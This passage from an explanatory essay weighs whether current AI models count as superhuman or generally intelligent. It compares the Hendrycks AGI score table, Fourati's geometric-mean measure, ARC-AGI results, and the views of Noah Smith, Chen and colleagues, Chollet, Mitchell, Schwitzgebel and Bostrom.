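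Sehwag and colleagues also gave the models background facts that experts had chosen for each question, which raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points on average. The models could already correctly answer direct questions about more than 70% of these facts. Yet most did worse when the list left those facts out, so they didn't always use them unless given them. Most models also did worse with background notes they wrote themselves than with no notes. These results fit the two-hop experiments, in which models could recall each fact but often failed to use one to reach the next. The newest models in the test date from late 2025, and their successors may be better at choosing relevant facts.

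### Two research papers

Making a discovery usually takes more than one prediction. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave research questions from two unpublished machine learning papers to agents running Claude Opus 4.8, so the agents couldn't have memorised or looked up the answers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original authors rejected both of the agents' papers.

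Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents fail, and researchers may judge a rival answer to their own question harshly. The failure probably wasn't specific to Claude, though, because GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results on the one paper Kirgis and colleagues tried it on. Unlike Price's question to GPT-5.4 Pro, these projects had no fixed statement to prove and no program that could check whether the work was right. The agents had to decide for themselves which experiments would make a convincing paper.

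## Whether breadth and speed count as superhuman capability

The researchers rejected papers written by agents whose underlying model had broader knowledge than any of the researchers. Whether that breadth makes the model superhuman depends on the definition. Some definitions require an ability beyond any person's, while others first require human-level performance in everything, so the same model can count as superhuman under one definition and not under another.

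### Ten abilities worth ten points each

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI with the full range of human mental abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as an AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult.

They based their list of abilities on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from more than a century of data on how people's test scores vary together. The theory separates crystallised intelligence, the knowledge a person has built up, from fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. In people, fluid intelligence starts to decline in early adulthood, while crystallised intelligence usually keeps growing for decades. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) matches crystallised intelligence with the definition's knowledge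 score and fluid intelligence with its reasoning score.

Each of the ten abilities is worth ten points.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
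| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The tests of memory storage check, for example, whether a model can repeat an address mentioned earlier in the day or describe the plot of a film it saw last weekend. GPT-5 scored zero on these tests because its weights don't change with use. On retrieval, it earned four of the six points for producing ideas and words fluently, but none of the four for avoiding hallucinations.

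### Why extra knowledge and speed earn nothing

The knowledge score has a low ceiling. A model earns both points for science if it is proficient in any two of physics, chemistry and biology. The top mark in Advanced Placement exams, which American high school students take for university credit, counts as proficiency. A model that is also proficient in virology and quantum computing gets no more points than a student who is proficient only in chemistry and biology. GPT-5 lost only one knowledge point, in the section on current affairs and popular culture.

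Hendrycks and colleagues set the ceiling deliberately. They wanted to measure what individual well-educated people can do, and they explicitly excluded "a superhuman aggregate" of everyone's knowledge. Their standard is therefore close to a single-human baseline, and the score does not count any lead over it.

Speed consists of ten tests worth one point each, and a model passes a test by matching the average well-educated adult. A model that writes 87 times as fast as an average typist therefore earns the same point as one that writes slightly faster than the typist. GPT-5 passed in reading, writing and simple arithmetic. It failed the other seven tests, which include reacting to a signal, finding a bell in a picture and moving a mouse pointer, mainly because it processed images and sound slowly. Unnecessary thinking time also counts against a model. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott,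 2025) describes GPT-5's speed as superhuman in text and mathematics but slower than people's at some tasks that involve perception or using a computer. Adam Khoja also co-wrote the definition.

A system with unlimited knowledge and unlimited speed could get at most 20 points for the two together. This cap is reasonable in a test of human-level generality, but it means the total can't be used to tell whether a system is superhuman at anything. GPT-5's score of 57 also doesn't mean it is 57% as capable as a typical graduate, because a typical graduate would lose points too. Full marks require proficiency in at least two sciences, two social sciences and two kinds of history, along with calculus and musical judgement. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that 100% describes someone "highly proficient" across the tests rather than anyone with a college degree, and they don't report a total for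 any person.

"A Definition of AGI" also gives little credit for search tools. It calls web search a "capability contortion", a strength that hides a weakness, because search makes up for a model's unreliable recall without fixing it. The definition allows search only for a few questions, such as those on current affairs.

### Making the gaps count

Adding up points across abilities lets strong abilities make up for missing ones. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) proposes a score that rewards balance instead.

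| System | First ability | Second ability | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Uneven | 90 | 10 | 50 | 30 |
| One-sided | 100 | 0 | 50 | 0 |

The arithmetic mean adds the scores and divides by two, so all three systems get 50. The geometric mean multiplies the scores and takes the square root, which gives the uneven system √(90 × 10) = 30. A zero in either ability makes the geometric mean zero.

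Both are cases of a more general formula for n abilities with scores s₁ to sₙ:

meanₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) ÷ n)^(1/p)

Setting p to 1 gives the arithmetic mean, and the result approaches the geometric mean as p approaches zero. Negative values of p penalise weak abilities even more. Fourati averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1, which lowers GPT-4's score from 27 to 7 and GPT-5's from 58 to 24. He gives GPT-5's arithmetic mean as 58 rather than 57.

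GPT-5's score of 24 depends heavily on how the formula handles its zero for memory storage. Fourati replaces each zero with a millionth of the adult level. With 1% instead, GPT-5 would have scored about 36, although a model with 1% of an adult's ability to form memories would be almost as forgetful. He also imagines a successor that scores 30% on memory storage and otherwise matches GPT-5. It would score around 55 by his formula, while the arithmetic mean would rise by only three points. The 24 mostly reflects one missing ability and is a poor measure of the other nine.

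In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects to giving every ability the same weight. He argues that a slow system can still learn over time, whereas one that can't retain anything lacks something essential. As an illustration, he suggests weights based partly on how closely each ability is tied to general intelligence in people, such as 14% for reasoning, 13% for knowledge and 6% for speed. These weights would raise GPT-5's total to 64, because they favour the abilities it is good at and give memory storage only 7%. To address his concern about memory more directly, he also proposes retesting a system after a delay, without access to the earlier session, to see which abilities last.

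### Scores for newer models

Nobody appears to have published a score under this definition for any model newer than GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. A year later, the official website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Newer models would probably score higher, since they reason better and some hallucinate much less. A model that earned full marks for reasoning and avoiding hallucinations, and matched GPT-5 on everything else, would score 64. A model that can't store new memories can score at most 90.

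Other tests of newer models also show uneven abilities. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimated eight groups of abilities for several systems. Memory for facts, language and social understanding were among the strongest, and planning and keeping track of out-of-sight objects were among the weakest. The two Gemini 3 models had the highest overall estimates, but the order of the abilities was much the same in every system. In *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026), six generations of Gemini models scored so high on factual knowledge that adding harder questions hardly lowered their scores.

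A scoring method could also give credit for going beyond human level. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes testing AI systems and a sample of people on the same ten mental faculties, then reporting where each system ranks among the people. A model in the 99th percentile for knowledge would score higher than one at the median. But the example profiles are hypothetical, so the method has not yet produced results for any real model.

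### The case that superintelligence is already here

The economics writer Noah Smith argued in March 2026, in *Superintelligence is already here, today*, that current AI is superintelligent despite its gaps. He suggests that a century ago most people would have counted fast calculation and a large memory as parts of intelligence. When computers surpassed people at both, people began to reserve the word for what machines still couldn't do, such as conversation and recognising complex patterns.

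Language models can now do many of those things at roughly human level, and they still have a computer's memory and speed. Noah Smith thinks this combination lets them do mental work that no person can, such as reading an entire scientific literature in minutes and extracting many of its basic conclusions. He adds that an AI can be an expert in all complex subjects at once, while a person can master only one or two.

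He doesn't think uneven abilities count against this. Chimpanzees have better working memory than people, and his pet rabbit distinguishes sounds better than he does, but nobody concludes that people lack general intelligence. He also thinks AI may never greatly surpass people at judgement, though it could still be superhuman in other areas. He compares this to talking with Terence Tao, who seems superhuman when discussing mathematics but would sound like a fairly smart ordinary person when discussing where to have lunch.

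The weakest part of Noah Smith's argument is the claim of expertise in everything. Scores on written tests support it better than the research projects do, and a model that reads thousands of papers may still misjudge which ones to believe. A scientist with a computer in 2021 also already had a version of the combination Smith describes, with human judgement alongside machine memory and speed. In the 1970s, mathematicians used a computer to prove that four colours are enough for any map, which Smith cites as a machine doing mental work that people couldn't. If such a partnership was already superintelligent, the change since then is smaller than his title suggests.

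He could reply that the human in the partnership was slow. A scientist can assess only a few papers a day, while a model can assess thousands, which no library can do. But the advantage depends on how often the model's assessments are right.

### Human-level generality without the superhuman tier

Chen, Belkin and colleagues take a position between the two in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (*Nature*, 2026). They argue that current models already have general intelligence and needn't be superintelligent to have it. They write that people are "no longer alone in the space of general intelligence" (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*).

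Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, explains that the essay sorts the evidence into three tiers. The first tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation, at the level of the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a person from a machine through text. In a separate experiment in March 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The second, expert tier requires gold medals at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields and competent practical reasoning. The third, superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. Chen and his co-authors think the leading models have reached the first two tiers.

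Speed doesn't count here either, because the essay treats it as a possible result of general intelligence rather than part of its definition. Breadth does count, as competence across several fields, but knowing more fields than any person doesn't put a model in the superhuman tier. That tier measures exceptional originality, which is closer to Patel's question about discoveries than to the claim that models know more than anyone. Its name is a little misleading, since a few people have made revolutionary breakthroughs, while no person has the factual breadth of a frontier model.

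Chen's group and Hendrycks's team both compare models with individual people but reach different verdicts. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) traces Hendrycks's negative result to requiring a system to match people across the full profile of abilities. Chen's group requires less, because no individual can do every mental task. They also point out that the physicist Stephen Hawking interacted almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and that his physical limitations did not make him less intelligent.

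The disagreement therefore depends on whether storing new memories is as inessential to intelligence as moving one's hands. The case of Henry Molaison supports both sides. After brain surgery in 1953, he could form almost no new conscious memories, yet he later scored 112 on an IQ test, above the average of 100. It would be odd to say he had no general intelligence. But he needed other people to look after him for the rest of his life, just as a model needs people to keep telling it what happened recently. Molaison had also learned normally for decades before the surgery, so his case doesn't show that a mind could become intelligent without forming memories.

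### Intelligence as efficient learning

On the strictest view, breadth is almost irrelevant. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it has had. He argues that developers can bring a system to a high level of skill by giving it unlimited training data. If one student learns to play chess well after 100 games and another needs a million to play equally well, the first is more intelligent by Chollet's definition.

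By this standard, a model trained on thousands of times as much text as a person can read would have to give far better answers than a person to count as equally efficient. Krakauer's definition of intelligence as doing more with less leads to the same conclusion.

Chollet designed a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI, in which stored facts should help very little. In the original version, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, uses small interactive games with no instructions, so the player has to discover the aim as well as the rules. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* says the games combine novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation, as real tasks for agents do.

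Models failed the ARC-AGI tests at first, and they should have kept failing if they could only reuse what they had stored. GPT-5 scored between 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, depending on the version. Fourati cites this to support his figure of 24%, though an easier or harder set of puzzles would have given a different number. By contrast, models had reached about 98% on the first version of the puzzles by 2026. The ARC Prize Foundation's results show that scores also changed quickly on the newest test, ARC-AGI-3, where people can solve every game.

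| 2026 | Model | Score on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, standard software | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI's memory features | 99.9% |

The last two scores belong to the same model, as the foundation explains in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026). Only the software that ran the model during the games differed. For the higher score, it used features that OpenAI had designed to manage what the model keeps in its context window. The lower score is fairer to compare with other models. The 37-point gap suggests that much of Astra's remaining trouble came from keeping track of long games, which fits the low memory scores under Hendrycks's definition.

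These results refute the claim that models can't cope with unfamiliar puzzles, but they don't undermine Chollet's definition, because the score doesn't account for training before the test. A developer can train a model on thousands of invented games of the same general kind, while a person who learns a new game in a few minutes has had no such practice. The foundation said it was not claiming Astra was AGI.

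Low scores on such tests can also underestimate a model's reasoning. Khoja and Hiscott report that models did much worse on puzzles from the original ARC-AGI when an engineer enlarged the grids without changing the logic. On Raven's Progressive Matrices, a visual reasoning test for people, top models scored 15 to 40 points higher when they got the puzzles as written descriptions instead of images, and did better than most people. Some of the failures seem to have come from poor perception rather than poor reasoning.

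Melanie Mitchell, one of the researchers behind the comparison with pocket calculators, is cautious about high scores for a different reason. In 2024, she and Martha Lewis gave people and GPT models letter puzzles such as "If abcd changes to abce, what should ijkl change to?" The models did well with the normal alphabet, but when the researchers shuffled it, the models' scores fell sharply while people's stayed high. In 2025, Mitchell and other colleagues asked models to explain the rules they had found in simple ARC-style puzzles. When the puzzles were in text form, OpenAI's o3 solved about as many as people did, but its rules relied more often on surface features of the grids.

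Mitchell's experiments suggest that, as with the bar exam, a high score is weaker evidence of ability in a model than in a person, because the model's success may not carry over to a slightly different task. The experiments used older models, and current ones may not make the same mistakes. Her point about how to interpret scores still applies, even to a score of 99.9%.

### Strange intelligence

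The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel thinks it is a mistake to measure AI's progress along a single line. In a 2026 paper, he and Kendra Chilson distinguish familiar intelligence, which has the pattern of strengths and weaknesses we expect from people, from strange intelligence. A strange intelligence may be superhuman in one area and worse than most people in another, or combine insight with a surprising blunder in the same area. They treat general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, and say that no non-arbitrary method can reduce this to one number.

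GPT-5 gets 97% of the available points across knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, but only 30% across vision and the three kinds of memory. Any overall score between the two depends on which abilities the scorer decides matter more.

A single scale works fairly well for people because their abilities tend to go together. Someone with an unusually good vocabulary, for example, is more likely than average to be good at puzzles. Psychologists have long argued over whether this pattern reflects a real general ability, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) finds a similar divide in the debate over AGI. *Turing cycles* (2026), a reply to Chen's essay, calls human-level intelligence a "complicated grab bag of abilities", so the answer to whether AI has it can be both yes and no.

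Some comparisons hold however the abilities are weighted. GPT-5 scores at least as high as GPT-4 on all ten abilities in the table, so it ranks higher under any weights. A future system that beat every person at every task would likewise be superhuman. The weights matter only when each side is better at something, as people and current models are.

On Schwitzgebel's view, neither a silly mistake nor an outstanding score on one test proves whether a model has outstanding general ability. Hospitals and law firms would learn more from testing a model on the work they do than from an overall score. Safety testers could also miss a model's stranger mistakes if they look only for the kinds that people make.

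### Speed and quality

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. He describes a speed superintelligence as one that can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly better at thinking. A collective superintelligence is made up of many lesser minds that together far outperform any existing mind.

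Bostrom illustrates speed superintelligence with a digital copy of a human brain that runs 10,000 times as fast as the original. It could read a book in seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. Current models produce text quickly enough, but they don't meet the other half of the definition, because they can't yet do everything a person would do in the years it takes to write a good thesis.

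Speed is not always a substitute for quality. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge asked in 1993 whether a dog's mind, running at very high speed for a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight. The answer is less clear for language models, because thinking for longer has let them solve problems that they couldn't solve immediately. GPT-5.4 Pro needed 80 minutes to find its proof of the Erdős conjecture. If a system can already recognise a good idea, extra speed can improve its results as well as deliver them sooner.

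Bostrom does not list factual breadth among his forms of superintelligence. He includes large storage capacity among the advantages a machine mind would have over a brain, but a machine would still need to reason well enough to use what it stored.

### Whether superhuman abilities can come first

A machine can clearly surpass people at one task before it reaches human level in general. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 but could do little besides play chess. Views differ on whether superhuman breadth and speed together amount to more than another narrow ability of this kind.

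| View | Can superhuman abilities come before general human-level AI? |
|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Yes. A model can be far ahead on some tasks while it lacks other abilities that adults have. |
| Noah Smith | Yes, and even superintelligence can come before AI matches people at everything. |
| Chen and colleagues | Single skills can. In their tiers, general intelligence comes first and revolutionary discoveries come later. |
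| Chollet | Superhuman skill can, because training can buy it. Superhuman intelligence would require learning more efficiently than people do. |
| Mitchell | Superhuman test scores can, but they may not carry over to related tasks. |
| Schwitzgebel | Yes, one ability at a time. There is no single moment at which AI reaches human level. |
| Bostrom | Single skills can. A speed superintelligence can't, because it has to be able to do everything a person can. |

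The order in which capabilities arrive matters because a system may have large effects without meeting anyone's definition of AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues list several types of AI that could arrive before AGI, including one that can run sophisticated cyberattacks on power grids and one that can engineer a pathogen that could cause a pandemic. Neither would need to recognise music or remember past conversations.
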